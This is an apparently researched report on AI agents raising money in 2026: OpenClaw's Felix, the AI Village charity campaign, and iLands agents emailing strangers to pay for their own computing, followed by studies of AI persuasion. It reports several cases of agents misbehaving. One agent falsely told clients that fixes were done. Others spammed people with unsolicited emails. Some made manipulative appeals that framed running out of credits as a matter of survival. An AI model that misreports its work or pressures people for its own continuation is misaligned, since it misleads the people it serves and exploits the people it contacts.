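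Some early buyers were probably just curious. Andrew Warner, who interviewed Felix and Eliason for Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417*, had bought the guide and called it "such a thin piece of work". Eliason had never read it. But curiosity can't easily explain $177,000. Many people were trying to get their own agents to work in early 2026, and Felix's fame advertised instructions for doing it. Much of that fame came from Eliason, whose posts about his agent had drawn hundreds of thousands of views before it had anything to sell.

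In Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason put the total cost at about $1,500, including the computer. The total was low partly because two flat-rate subscriptions costing $400 a month covered most of the model use, and because he counted nothing for his own time. He had a full-time job and said he only checked in every hour or two, but he still approved Felix's tweets and had supplied the keys for taking card payments. His company held the money. Felix told Warner that it needed Eliason for "every hard judgment call".

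The $90,000 in cryptocurrency apparently came from trading fees on a token a fan had launched. It was more than Felix had earned from sales by early March. Eliason told Bankless that if pumping a coin was the only way to make money, "it's not a business".

By then, Felix's company could get seed capital more easily than it could serve its customers. Investors had approached Eliason, but he said he had no idea what he would do with their money, and when he asked Felix, it had no use for the money either. The company already had $165,000 and 45 potential customers for custom-built agents, each worth $2,000 plus $500 a month. But Felix kept forgetting what it had promised clients, and in one case it sent three emails saying that a fault was fixed when it wasn't. Within weeks, Eliason had stopped taking most of this work and was referring new customers to a partner.

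## April 2026: more capable agents raise $510

In April 2026, AI Digest had the AI Village agents repeat their charity fundraiser with much more capable models and very little human help. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), about a quarter of the $1,984 that the 2025 agents had raised. These were again pass-through donations, so the agents never held the money.

### The agents and their rules

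By this time the Village had about twelve agents, which AI Digest divided between two chat rooms. The #best room had the most capable model from each leading company, and #rest had the others. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the members of #best in late March. *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), one of the Gemini agent's many posts on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, names these three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the team. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the team for the last few days.

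Meanwhile, the agents in #rest were playing a role-playing game. AI Digest reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of them to reach level 20 as Rogue. But AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* exaggerated by saying that a team of twelve agents was running the fundraiser, and falsely called it their first major project.

AI Digest wanted the two campaigns to run for a similar number of hours. The 2025 agents worked for 66 hours over 38 days. In 2026 the Village ran for four hours every weekday, so the campaign, from about 2 to 24 April, came to 68 hours over 23 days.

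Viewers could no longer write in the group chat, which AI Digest had closed the previous August. The operators also sent few messages. Binksmith says they typically send one to start a goal and between one and four more during the week.

The agents also needed permission to approach people. This rule goes back to the week of Christmas 2025, when AI Digest told the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The programmer Dan Abramov complained that spam was not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Binksmith then banned emails to anyone who had not written to the agents first.

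Binksmith describes the later version of the rule, which covers posts on websites meant for humans as well as messages to individuals. The agent submits the text and the recipient, and AI Digest approves the message if it would be of substantial value to that person. An appeal for donations is unlikely to pass this test, since most of the benefit goes to the charity's patients. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them or to write to AIs outside the Village.

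Binksmith introduced a tool for making these requests on 14 April, almost two weeks into the campaign, but a bug lost all of that day's requests. Tekofsky fixed the bug the next day. Around then, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the team had asked to post on several sites and was still waiting for an answer.

### Twenty-nine pages and a lot of posts to other AIs

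The agents produced more than their predecessors. Their campaign website had 29 pages. They made two YouTube videos, a trivia quiz about MSF and a memory game about medical logistics. They also wrote a guide to getting an employer to match a donation, and a poem that visitors could read once the total reached $500. In *New YouTube Video* (2026), gemini-3-1-pro offered donors free code reviews and custom scripts.

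Some of this depended on Minuteandone, the campaign's most active human supporter. Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, noticed that the links under a video were cut off, and objected to a thank-you letter generator on the website because the agents had not written the letters. The agents fixed each problem quickly. Closing the chat had therefore greatly reduced human help but had not ended it.

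Tekofsky reports in the newsletter AI Village (2026) that most of the publicity was aimed at other AIs. Her article is subtitled "It helps if your donors are human". ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, had 187,460 comments, and Claude Opus had written 187,270 of them.

Tekofsky sees this as a habit left over from March, when the agents had spent a week meeting agents outside the Village. The outreach rule must have encouraged it too, because AIs were the only audience the agents could approach without waiting for approval. But most AIs have no money, so such a post can raise funds only if another agent reads it and mentions it to its owner, and the owner cares enough to donate. Minuteandone had suggested the campaign's slogan for this, "Tell your human to donate".

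The agents did little better with humans. GPT-5.4 attracted barely ten followers on X, compared with hundreds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier. On the EA Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) wrote that gifts to MSF were among the most effective according to "EA-aligned analysis", but did not say whose analysis it was. Readers downvoted two later updates by Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026). A commenter referred the agents to the forum's rules on spam and said they had not explained what MSF had to do with effective altruism.

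### The donations and the wrong record

The table combines the agents' published totals with AI Digest's final count. The agents number the Village's days from 2 April 2025, and AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) gives the formula for converting day numbers to dates. The last column shows the average gift from donors who arrived since the previous row.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Donors | Average new gift |
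|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | $33 |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | $50 |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 | $45 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | $30 |
| mid-April | $320 | 12 | $14 |
| during the "sprint" | $350 | 14 | $15 |
| about 24 April | $510 | 17 | $53 |

The agents reached about 10% of the donation page's $5,000 goal. For much of the campaign, though, they were trying to beat $232, the amount they thought the 2025 agents had raised. They had seen that figure on one agent's page. On 10 April the total reached $235, and gemini-3-1-pro announced this in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*

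Four days later, Binksmith told them that the real figure was $1,984. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (2026), by gemini-3-1-pro, includes the correction. The $232 may have been an early total that nobody had updated. The agents had built 29 pages for the campaign but apparently hadn't checked its most important number. They could have caught the mistake, because the larger of the two 2025 fundraising pages is still online and shows $1,481.

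The mistake may also have cost the agents money. After beating the supposed record, they set a new target of $250 and told readers they needed only $15 more. The next eight donors gave $14 each on average, while the other nine gave $44. People often take their cue from the amount a fundraiser mentions, and $15 is very little. The 2025 pages had asked for help towards $3,500. Eight gifts are too few to prove this, and those donors may simply have had less to spare.

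After the correction, the agents announced a 48-hour drive to reach $500. *Sprint to $500* (2026), by gemini-3-1-pro, gives the total at the start as $330 from 13 donors. *48-Hour Sprint*, also by gemini-3-1-pro, invited readers to claim one of the next "donor seats" on a page with a countdown. The next update showed only one more donor, who had given $20. The campaign eventually passed $500 because three people gave a total of $160, almost a third of everything it raised.

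Binksmith estimates that the Village's computing and infrastructure cost around $10,000 a month. If the agents had been allowed to keep the $510, it would have paid to run the whole Village for about a day and a half, or four of its roughly fifteen agents for perhaps six days.

### What the donors wrote

The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, by Claude Opus 46 Model (2026), shows six donors, five of whom left a message. One wrote "You guys are precious!!" and told the agents to enjoy the process. Another sent love and a poem. A third called the charity excellent and the agents trailblazers. All five messages address or mention the agents. Two also praise the cause, but none mentions patients or medicine.

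A donor called Jordan Alikeldev wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother," expressing a sort of kinship with the agents that goes further than finding them cute. The donor seems to be the GitHub user AliKelDev, who had earlier posted on X to verify the Gemini agent's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

One gift came jointly from a person named Evan and a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, which described him as its "principal", meaning the person it works for. They had met the Village's agents during the March week of contact with outsiders, and their message refers to a conversation about what identity means for "discontinuous minds". The money was presumably Evan's, and the message doesn't show who suggested giving it. Still, this is the only donation that fits the agents' plan to reach humans through their AIs.

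Two of these five donors had dealt with the agents before they gave. People who leave messages are probably fonder of the agents than people who donate without leaving one, so the other donors may have had different reasons. But the messages suggest that personal contact mattered, as it had for the viewers who chatted with the agents in 2025.

### Why the second campaign raised less

The 2025 pages listed 26 supporters with an average gift of $76, and the 2026 campaign had 17 donors with an average gift of $30. The number of donors fell to 65.4% of the 2025 figure and the average gift to 39.3%, so the 2026 campaign raised about 26% as much money.

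The total fell more because gifts were smaller than because there were fewer donors. If the 17 donors had given $76 each, the campaign would have raised about $1,300, compared with $780 if 26 people had given $30 each.

Some people may have given to both pages in 2025, which would mean that the number of donors fell by less than it seems. If all nine Malaria Consortium donors also gave to Helen Keller International, only 17 people gave that year, at an average of $117, and the number of donors did not fall at all. That is unlikely, because the agents had opened the second page for Europeans who could not use the first.

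Tekofsky blames the loss of viewers. They could no longer talk to the agents, she says, and a fundraiser run by AI agents was less of a novelty because such agents had become ordinary. The Village's agents were also no longer the only ones asking for money for this charity. An undated page, *An Autonomous AI is Raising Money for Doctors Without Borders*, describes an appeal by three agents built on Claude.

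Both reasons are plausible, but they explain a smaller audience better than they explain smaller gifts. Several other things had changed as well:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | MSF |
| Donation site | JustGiving | Every.org |
| Viewers in the chat | yes | no |
| Approval to contact people | not required | required |
| Length | 38 days | about 23 days |
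| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |

The 2026 campaign's shorter length can't explain much of the difference in the totals. The 2025 agents had raised $1,704 after three weeks, by 23 April, more than three times what the 2026 agents had raised at the same stage.

The choice of charity may have put off the effective altruists in the audience, and the forum's response to the MSF appeal was cold, but MSF is far better known to everyone else. Every.org's page for the charity, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, also lists a fundraiser called NetHackathon X, which raised $1,050 from 15 supporters, or $70 each. That is close to the 2025 agents' average, so a small fundraiser for MSF on the same website can attract gifts well above $30. The page lists $505 from 16 supporters for the agents, which suggests that the remaining $5 came from one person who gave through MSF's own site.

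The outreach rule closed off some ways of finding new donors, and the agents wrote as if it was holding them back. In 2025, however, agents without such a rule had raised little by approaching strangers on Reddit and the EA Forum. If viewers gave most of the money that year, as Tekofsky says, the rule probably reduced donations to the 2026 campaign less than the closed chat did. It may have done more harm indirectly, by steering the agents towards audiences of AIs.

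The timing of the donations is evidence against the simplest novelty explanation, that people had already lost interest when the second campaign began. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* reports that the 2025 agents collected $257 within a week. The 2026 agents had $235 after about eight days. By mid-April, the totals were roughly $400 for 2025 and $320 for 2026. The 2025 campaign then raised about $1,300 more by 23 April, while the 2026 campaign added only $190 before it closed.

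Something therefore happened in the second half of April 2025 that did not happen again. News coverage may have brought new viewers, in which case novelty still mattered, but indirectly, by attracting journalists. People who had been chatting with the agents for two weeks may have grown attached to them. Or a few people may have made large gifts. If five people had given $200 each in 2025, for example, the other 21 gifts would have averaged $47.

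The fall in the number of donors could be due to chance alone. If each of the 43 donations were equally likely to arrive in either year, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 17 would occur about one time in five.

One repeat can't separate these explanations, because the charity, the chat, the outreach rule and the public's familiarity with agents all changed together, and any of them could have produced the $510. Tekofsky doesn't claim to have separated them, and calls the Village a field experiment in a world that had already seen its first fundraiser run by AI agents.

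Knowing which explanation is right would be useful because an operator can reopen a chat but can't restore the agents' novelty. AI Digest could run a third campaign for MSF under the same outreach rule, with the chat open to viewers. If donations recovered, the closed chat would be the most likely cause of the fall. But with only about 20 donors, one or two generous people could produce the same result.

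## August to December 2026: thousands of iLands agents ask strangers for money

Agents on iLands emailed strangers to ask for money for their own running costs, unlike the AI Village's agents, which raised money for charities and never received any of it. The emails were reaching journalists by August 2026, and within a few weeks academics, podcasters and software developers were getting them too.

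iLands is a free app on which people create agents with a name, a face and a personality. The agents then chat with one another, publish pictures and songs, and advertise services. They can also have email addresses, research the web and contact people if their permissions allow it, as Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines*, citing the company's documentation. The founder, Kaixin Tang, claims to be a former head of product at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tangermann could not verify Tang's identity, but Ernie Smith of Tedium concluded that Tang appears to be a real person who had worked there.

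### Credits and Deep Rest

According to Tang's figures, which no outsider seems to have checked, a dollar is worth about 1,000 credits and the average agent uses 230 credits a day. At that rate, an agent with no income runs out in 13 days if it started with 3,000 credits, or 43 days if it started with 10,000.

When an agent's credits reach zero, it stops acting and enters a state that the company calls Deep Rest. Tang describes this state as recoverable, so the agent can resume once it has credits again.

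In an essay published in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026), an agent called Sarah Kelly wrote that a short reply costs about 10 credits, an image 50 to 150, and ten seconds of video as much as 1,000. The average agent's daily 230 credits would buy 23 short replies or one to four images. Sarah Kelly estimated that it uses a few hundred to a few thousand credits a day, and an agent that busy runs out much sooner.

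| Credits used per day | Runway from 3,000 credits | Runway from 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 230 (company's average) | 13 days | 43 days |
| 500 | 6 days | 20 days |
| 2,000 | 1.5 days | 5 days |

Tang counted only 173 agents in Deep Rest when the platform had more than 27,000. That share, about 0.6%, is lower than expected with runways this short.

The others were not necessarily covering their own costs. Many were probably too new to have run out. On 23 October iLands counted 77,508 active agents, so roughly two thirds of them must have joined after Tang gave the earlier figure. Some owners presumably bought credits for their agents, since the website has a "Recharge" page. The company also counts agents in "low power mode" as active.

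Agents can earn credits from one another, but every action uses some up, so the total falls unless the company hands out more or a human pays. Demand inside the platform is also weak. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, asked why users would pay for another agent's work when they can create their own agent to do it.

iLands is almost certainly the largest donor to the agents. At Tang's exchange rate, the starting balances it gave 27,000 agents come to between $81,000 and $270,000. The true cost may be higher, since Tang says the company also subsidises the agents' computing. The agents' emails were attempts to get more money from other people.

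### What the emails asked for

Most of the published emails offered work, often for $20 or $25. On 31 August the founder of DB Pro, a software product, published one from an agent called Razzlo, which offered to research DB Pro's competitors within 48 hours for $20. A week later, an agent called Christopher wrote to Kgomo about Caveat, his publishing tool. It argued that Caveat was positioned against the wrong rival, proposed a paid memo on the subject, and added that "no is a complete answer". Smith heard from Leo Ashford, an agent that had found a myth about the origin of the 404 error in a poem on Tedium's error page.

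Each of these agents had done a little unpaid research on the recipient before asking for money. Kgomo found this harder to deal with than ordinary spam. An irrelevant pitch takes a second to reject, but a plausible criticism of one's own project takes some thought, and a person who gets dozens of them can't give them all that attention.

Other pitches were less careful. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists one agent offering to describe what it saw on exposed surveillance cameras and another offering to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. One email offered a story tip under the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". Three more messages arrived while Koebler was working on the article.

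Jeff Sebo, who studies the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few only asked questions, such as one about AI embodiment, but most asked for money, as a donation or in return for work.

An agent looking for someone who might care about its situation would find Sebo, as would every other agent that ran the same search. Each of the 40 agents may have sent only one polite email.

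An agent sent a more pointed appeal to Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, writing that whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work was "itself an open question in your field". This made a refusal look like a statement about AI welfare, even if Berg simply didn't want the work. Berg called it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI.

Yun, the agent with no orders in 26 days, hoped to earn $20, which would cover 87 days at the average rate of spending. Yun told Tangermann that its email to one publication had bounced and that it had not pitched another because that publication had a policy against AI-written submissions.

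The agent Valdris tried and failed to sell *The Wrong Song*, a five-page adventure it had written for the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and published parts of its activity log that cover the attempt almost day by day. On 11 September it asked the games publication *Rascal* to announce the adventure, priced at 2,500 credits (about $2.50), payable in the iLands app. The next day Valdris read that another site, EN World, did not accept AI-generated work, and did not email the site. On 15 September it looked up contact details for three more outlets. On 16 September a *Rascal* staff member who did not realise that Valdris was an AI replied and explained the site's policy against AI. Valdris recorded that *Rascal* had said no.

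Publicity might not have helped much. Codega read the adventure and found that it had no stat blocks, the lists of numbers needed to run a fight with a monster. The players were supposed to pick magic mushrooms that the text never described. The mystery involved three dragons, although the adventure was for beginners' characters. A sale at $2.50 would have paid for almost eleven days of average use, but anyone who had read *The Wrong Song* had little reason to buy it.

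Emailing strangers can still make financial sense for an agent because it is cheap. If researching and sending a pitch costs 100 credits (10 cents), and one pitch in 100 leads to a $25 sale, the agent spends $10 on pitches for every $25 it earns, not counting the cost of doing the work. If each recipient spends half a minute on the email, each sale also takes up 50 minutes of other people's time, which the agent doesn't pay for.

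Even with these odds, an agent could easily run out of credits before its first sale. A balance of 3,000 credits pays for 30 pitches, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With a larger starting gift of 10,000 credits, the agent can send 100 pitches, and its chance rises to 63%. The actual success rate is unknown, and if almost nobody is buying, it may be far below one in 100.

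### The $8 essay

Conor Bronsdon, host of the AI podcast Chain of Thought, seems to be the only customer who has published what he paid an iLands agent. He became interested after the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted an email from another agent, Pip, on X. Bronsdon wrote to Pip and got no answer, but other agents soon wrote to him. One of them, Carl, had found him through a podcast directory and offered to compose theme music for $25. Bronsdon asked his readers whether he should accept.

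Sarah Kelly's offer of an essay on what it costs to be an agent interested him more. The agent sent him a card payment link, and he paid $5. After reading the draft, he sent edits and paid another $3 for a longer section with more of the agent's perspective.

The $8 would buy 8,000 credits, enough for 35 days at the platform's average rate. Card fees at a typical American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment would take 83 cents from the two payments, leaving enough for about 31 days. Sarah Kelly uses more credits than the average agent. The full $8 would last 16 days at 500 credits a day and four days at 2,000.

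Bronsdon got something for his money, since the essay ran in a newsletter with a paying sponsor. But a chatbot could have written one on the same subject for free, so he paid at least partly out of curiosity about an agent that had to cover its own costs. He left readers to judge whether it was worth $8.

In the essay, Sarah Kelly divides its income into three phases. It first received gifts from someone who "decided I was worth keeping" before it had earned anything. Then it did paid work on the platform, including a research briefing. The third phase was Bronsdon's payment, the first from outside the platform. The essay doesn't identify the giver or give the size of the gifts, and it is weak evidence because a language model wrote it for a customer who had asked for a personal story. But the order is plausible, since every iLands agent starts with credits it hasn't earned.

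iLands had also removed some practical obstacles that had stopped earlier agents. Sarah Kelly had an email address and a way to accept card payments, whereas AI Digest had found that an agent couldn't open a shop without a "legal human" behind it. Bronsdon does not mention dealing with Sarah Kelly's owner at all. What the agent had to do for itself was find someone willing to pay.

Bronsdon's dollars paid for credits on iLands, so the agent didn't hold the money. In practice, a gift to an iLands agent pays iLands for computing that the agent can use.

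### The sales that iLands reports

By 23 October the company's website was promoting 20 "featured agents", several of which had supposedly earned money. These are the cases with a payment or a sale.

| Agent | What it sold, according to iLands | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | a contract to improve a business's local visibility | $105 |
| Miya | a licence for a two-song series | $100 |
| Arden | a history of the Hoosac Tunnel | $25 |
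| Colin Grigson | a bassline for someone else's song | $25 |
| Aria Darklight | a *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure | $20 |
| Ulrika Mulberry | a novel on Amazon, to one reader | not given |
| Pip | a commission | not given |
| Zack Addy | not given | not given |

The stated amounts add up to $275. The company doesn't name any of the buyers in these descriptions, and none seems to have come forward. Miya's $100 licence is therefore unconfirmed. The licensee could have been a stranger who liked the songs, another iLands user, or someone who knew Miya's owner.

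iLands describes Arden's $25 as the first "fully completed" case of outside income in a programme called First Paycheck. The wording suggests that other sales in the programme had not got that far. The description of Kristie Hart mentions a contract for $105 but not whether the client has paid.

Some of the money was a gift, even by the company's account. Aria Darklight's buyer paid $20 for an adventure priced at $13, so $7 was a tip. The sale came 43 minutes after the launch, which suggests the buyer was already following the agent. Kristie Hart's contract is the most commercially interesting case, because a business that wants customers to find it online has an ordinary reason to pay.

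Zack Addy had written to Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, who shared the letter. The company calls this agent the earliest verified dollar earner in its records, but doesn't give the amount or say whether Ord paid it. By 2 September Ord had also received an email from Sam Ellis, which introduced itself as an AI agent and journalist and was looking into why agents were asking researchers for help or funding. Kgomo reproduces part of the email but warns that the screenshot does not establish who sent it.

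### Pip

Pip's email did more than any other to make iLands known. Shevlin, who works on AI ethics at Google DeepMind, posted it on 9 September, describing the sender as "about 12 days old" and looking for freelance work to sustain its budget. His post had 1.19 million views by the time Bronsdon reproduced it.

Pip's age fits the platform's credit figures fairly well. After 12 days of average use, an agent that started with 3,000 credits would have 240 left, enough for about one more day. But if Pip had started with 10,000, it would still have had a month left.

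iLands says that the email led to a reply, a paid commission and a public debate. Many people saw the reply and the debate, but the commission is harder to trace. The company has not named the client or the price, and no other public account seems to identify either. It is easy to assume that Shevlin paid, but iLands doesn't claim that he did.

Bronsdon suspected that people who had seen the post emailed Pip until it ran out of credits. This is a guess, but it is possible, since Shevlin had shared Pip's address in the thread. If one viewer in a thousand had written and Pip had sent each a short reply at 10 credits, it would have used 11,900 credits, more than the largest starting balance. Or Pip may have received Bronsdon's message and not answered it.

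If Bronsdon was right, Pip lost a willing customer because of its fame, since he went on to pay a different agent. HustleGPT had benefited much more from its publicity because Fall handled the messages himself, without spending the project's balance, but an iLands agent that answers everyone needs at least some of them to pay.

### Is it spam?

Most of the recipients thought so. IFLScience's *iLands* (2026) called the platform a "dystopian AI farm" in its headline, and Koebler noted that Smith and Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had already documented the emails as spam.

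Kgomo was less sure that "spam" was the right word. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, defines it as unsolicited bulk email, even if the contents are useful. Christopher's message was unsolicited, but it was about Kgomo's own project, and one email doesn't show whether the sender was writing in bulk.

Whether the messages to Sebo look like bulk mail depends on who counts as the sender. If each agent does, he received about 40 individual letters, perhaps one from each. If iLands does, he received about 40 unsolicited messages from one company in a week, which looks much more like bulk mail. The second view makes more sense, because iLands runs the agents' software and can change what all of them are able to send. Kgomo proposes that an agent should disclose whose authority it is acting on, what that authority allows, and how to reach somebody who can stop it.

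Smith, a freelance writer, had a different complaint. The agents were offering to do the kind of research he is paid for, at prices no human could live on. He compared iLands to Fiverr, a marketplace for cheap freelance work, with bots as the freelancers. He found it deeply insulting that bots were trying to take work he needed.

Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Tang similarly told Berg that no human had specified whom to target or how to frame the request.

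This may well be true of those emails. An agent that can see its balance falling and has an email account doesn't need an instruction to ask for money. But iLands gave the agents both the falling balance and the means to contact strangers, so it was still responsible for what they sent. Other emails may have had more human input. Codega thought a user called Maltrix had probably told Valdris to create a product and market it.

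### The appeals to sympathy

Tangermann objected most strongly to some agents' attempts to make readers feel sorry for them. Yun had written that its shrinking budget made looking for work a "survival mechanic", and its profile picture appeared to show a child of perhaps ten or twelve. Tangermann compared the effect to Dickens, with readers left to imagine that an AI child would be unplugged for lack of $20.

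The complaint about survival is justified. An agent that runs out of credits goes into Deep Rest, which Sarah Kelly's essay describes calmly: "I don't die. I sleep". There is also no real deadline, because a payment next month should wake the agent just as well as one today. An honest appeal would explain that the agent will pause until someone adds credits, though most readers would presumably find that less moving.

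But a pause lasts forever if nobody pays. The website describes Sanctuary, a mutual-aid network that agents set up for other agents whose owners have abandoned them, with a public ledger of the credits it uses. Sanctuary can wake an agent by giving it credits from agents that still have some. But it can't increase the total number of credits, so an abandoned agent still ultimately depends on the company or a human.

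There is less evidence about childlike portraits. Tangermann's headline refers to agents "pretending to be children", but Yun is the article's only example, and its email was openly from an AI agent. The childlike portrait was on Yun's profile page, which a recipient might never open. Sarah Kelly wrote that Yun's first purchase was a picture of its own face, for 100 credits, but it is unclear whether Yun or its owner chose to portray a child. Tang did not mention portraits when replying to Sebo and Berg, and there is no sign that iLands has restricted them.

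In *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks*, published in the *Dublin Inquirer* on 4 December, Neylon (2026) complained in the headline that the agents had also given lectures on ethics, and then asked, "Why do I still hope they survive?" The question suggests that an agent can annoy a journalist and still win some goodwill. However, most of the people who wrote about these emails gave the agents publicity instead of money for credits.

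IFLScience also took the agents' side, joking that if AI ever becomes sentient, nobody should tell it about iLands. On this view, making agents work for their computing at all is objectionable. Tang had said that the aim was to give the agents a chance to develop on their own, not to stress them, and that scarcity reflected what computing costs. Computing does cost money, but iLands chose to show each agent a personal balance and to halt any agent whose balance reached zero. A company could pay the same bill without telling its agents about it.

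### Changes since September

The one visible result of the complaints was an unsubscribe link, which appeared in the emails by mid-September. Koebler confirmed that it let people block a single agent or all of iLands. The CAN-SPAM Act, the American law on commercial email, permits unsolicited messages but requires a way to opt out, so this was the minimum the company could do. It also left the work of stopping the emails to the recipients, who could opt out only after getting at least one.

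Tang told Sebo that the company was also reviewing rate limits, controls to stop further contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably check whether other agents had already written to the same person. Deduplication would have helped Sebo the most, since a limit on each agent does little when 40 agents write once each. It is unclear whether iLands has introduced any of these measures.

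Some agents had moved away from cold emails by October, or at least said they had. The website describes Rob, a songwriter that "chose an open door over cold outreach" and offers a free first verse from a public storefront. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), a blog post by an iLands agent, fact-checks coverage of the agent's own platform. It confirms the main story, quotes Tang's statement that autonomy was "no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox", and points out that Smith had given several different counts of the emails he received. The post ends by inviting readers to send in a claim for checking, which is still advertising but doesn't add to anyone's inbox.

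iLands kept growing. In August it said that more than 700 agents had accounts on X, and by 23 October it counted 5,210 that had been active there. Its agents had published almost 3.3 million posts and updates, although the company warns that this figure may count some items twice.

The live figures on the company's front page do not include income, and there seems to be no public total of what the agents have earned from outsiders. The payments with a stated amount, including Bronsdon's, add up to $283. That would keep one average agent running for more than three years, but even a hundred times that amount would be only 37 cents per active agent. The true total is probably higher than $283, since iLands chose which agents to feature and some buyers may not have disclosed their purchases. But iLands advertises even a single $20 sale, so it would have good reason to publish a large total if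 it had one.

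## Studies of whether people give money when an AI asks

Nobody knows what share of the people who heard from an iLands agent paid it, because refusals aren't counted. Experiments avoid this problem by giving every participant the same sum and recording what each one does with it. In recent experiments, language models raised money for charities at least as well as the humans they competed with. But no published experiment seems to have measured how much real money people will give to an AI for its own use.

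### Real money for charities

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI and professional fundraisers. In the study, 2,888 online participants each received a £1 bonus and had a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI and the canvassers each tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards, all participants could give any part of the £1 to the charity.

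Claude increased the average gift by 21.3p over the control group, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave about 13p more. The canvassers were professionals who earned £140 an hour in the study, and their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

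Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. An agent asking for its own running costs can make only a weaker appeal. An average iLands agent, for example, could say that $1 keeps it running for four days, which is concrete but not very moving.

The researchers also paid participants for their attention, which an agent writing to strangers has to get for free. Participants earned about £12 an hour and the typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so each conversation cost about £2 and raised an extra 21p.

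About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 to keep or donate. By then, neither the earlier conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

A larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. Several models talked to British adults about real petitions, on subjects from child poverty to the treatment of pigs. In the experiment that measured donations, 8,000 participants had bonuses of between 50p and £4. A persuasive conversation increased the average gift to the group behind the petition by 8p, or by 12p when the bonus was £2 or more.

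Across the actions measured, the effects were concentrated among people who had already supported the petition, so the AI was mostly getting existing sympathisers to act rather than persuading new ones. If this also applies to an agent that asks for money for itself, its likely donors are people who already care about AI systems, who are probably far fewer than those who care about child poverty.

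AI-written appeals had only a tiny advantage over human-written ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six social media posts for six cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
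| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | students and graduates in behavioural science | members of the public competing for $10 prizes |
| Share who gave anything | 90% | 77% |
| Average total gift | about 8 cents | about 7 cents |
| Average per AI-written post | 1.42 cents | 1.33 cents |
| Average per human-written post | 1.27 cents | 1.05 cents |

The difference was statistically significant both times, but it was less than a third of a cent per post. The high share of donors is weak evidence about ordinary fundraising, because people can easily give away 10 cents they have just received.

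### When people know that an AI is asking

The people who talked to Claude did not know whether it was human, and the readers in Caffier and colleagues' study did not know who had written the posts. The AI Village's agents and the iLands agents mostly say that they are AIs, so it matters whether people give less when they know an AI is asking.

Charity appeals written by an AI seem to increase donations. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters written by an AI, by people, or by one and then edited by the other. All of them increased donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when readers learned that an AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a human's letter.

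The dataset *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) covers four studies of willingness to donate. People who learned that an AI had designed an appeal were less willing to give than people who learned that a human had. This may be because they were more likely to think the charity was trying to manipulate them. The difference shrank when the charity explained that using AI saved on overheads.

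In the 2019 "Persuasion for Good" dialogues, online workers tried to persuade one another to give to Save the Children. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) tested a chatbot that asked for donations under the names "Jessie" and "Jessie (bot)".

AI labels may matter less outside fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their canvasser paper that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. One possible explanation is that readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas donors have to trust whoever is asking.

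The AI Village's first donors knew that they were dealing with AIs and still gave $76 on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the disclosure experiments. In those, an AI did work that people expected a human to do, and readers may have found that lazy or insincere, whereas the Village's donors had come to watch the AIs. An agent that discloses that it is an AI may therefore lose ordinary donors but gain a few enthusiasts.

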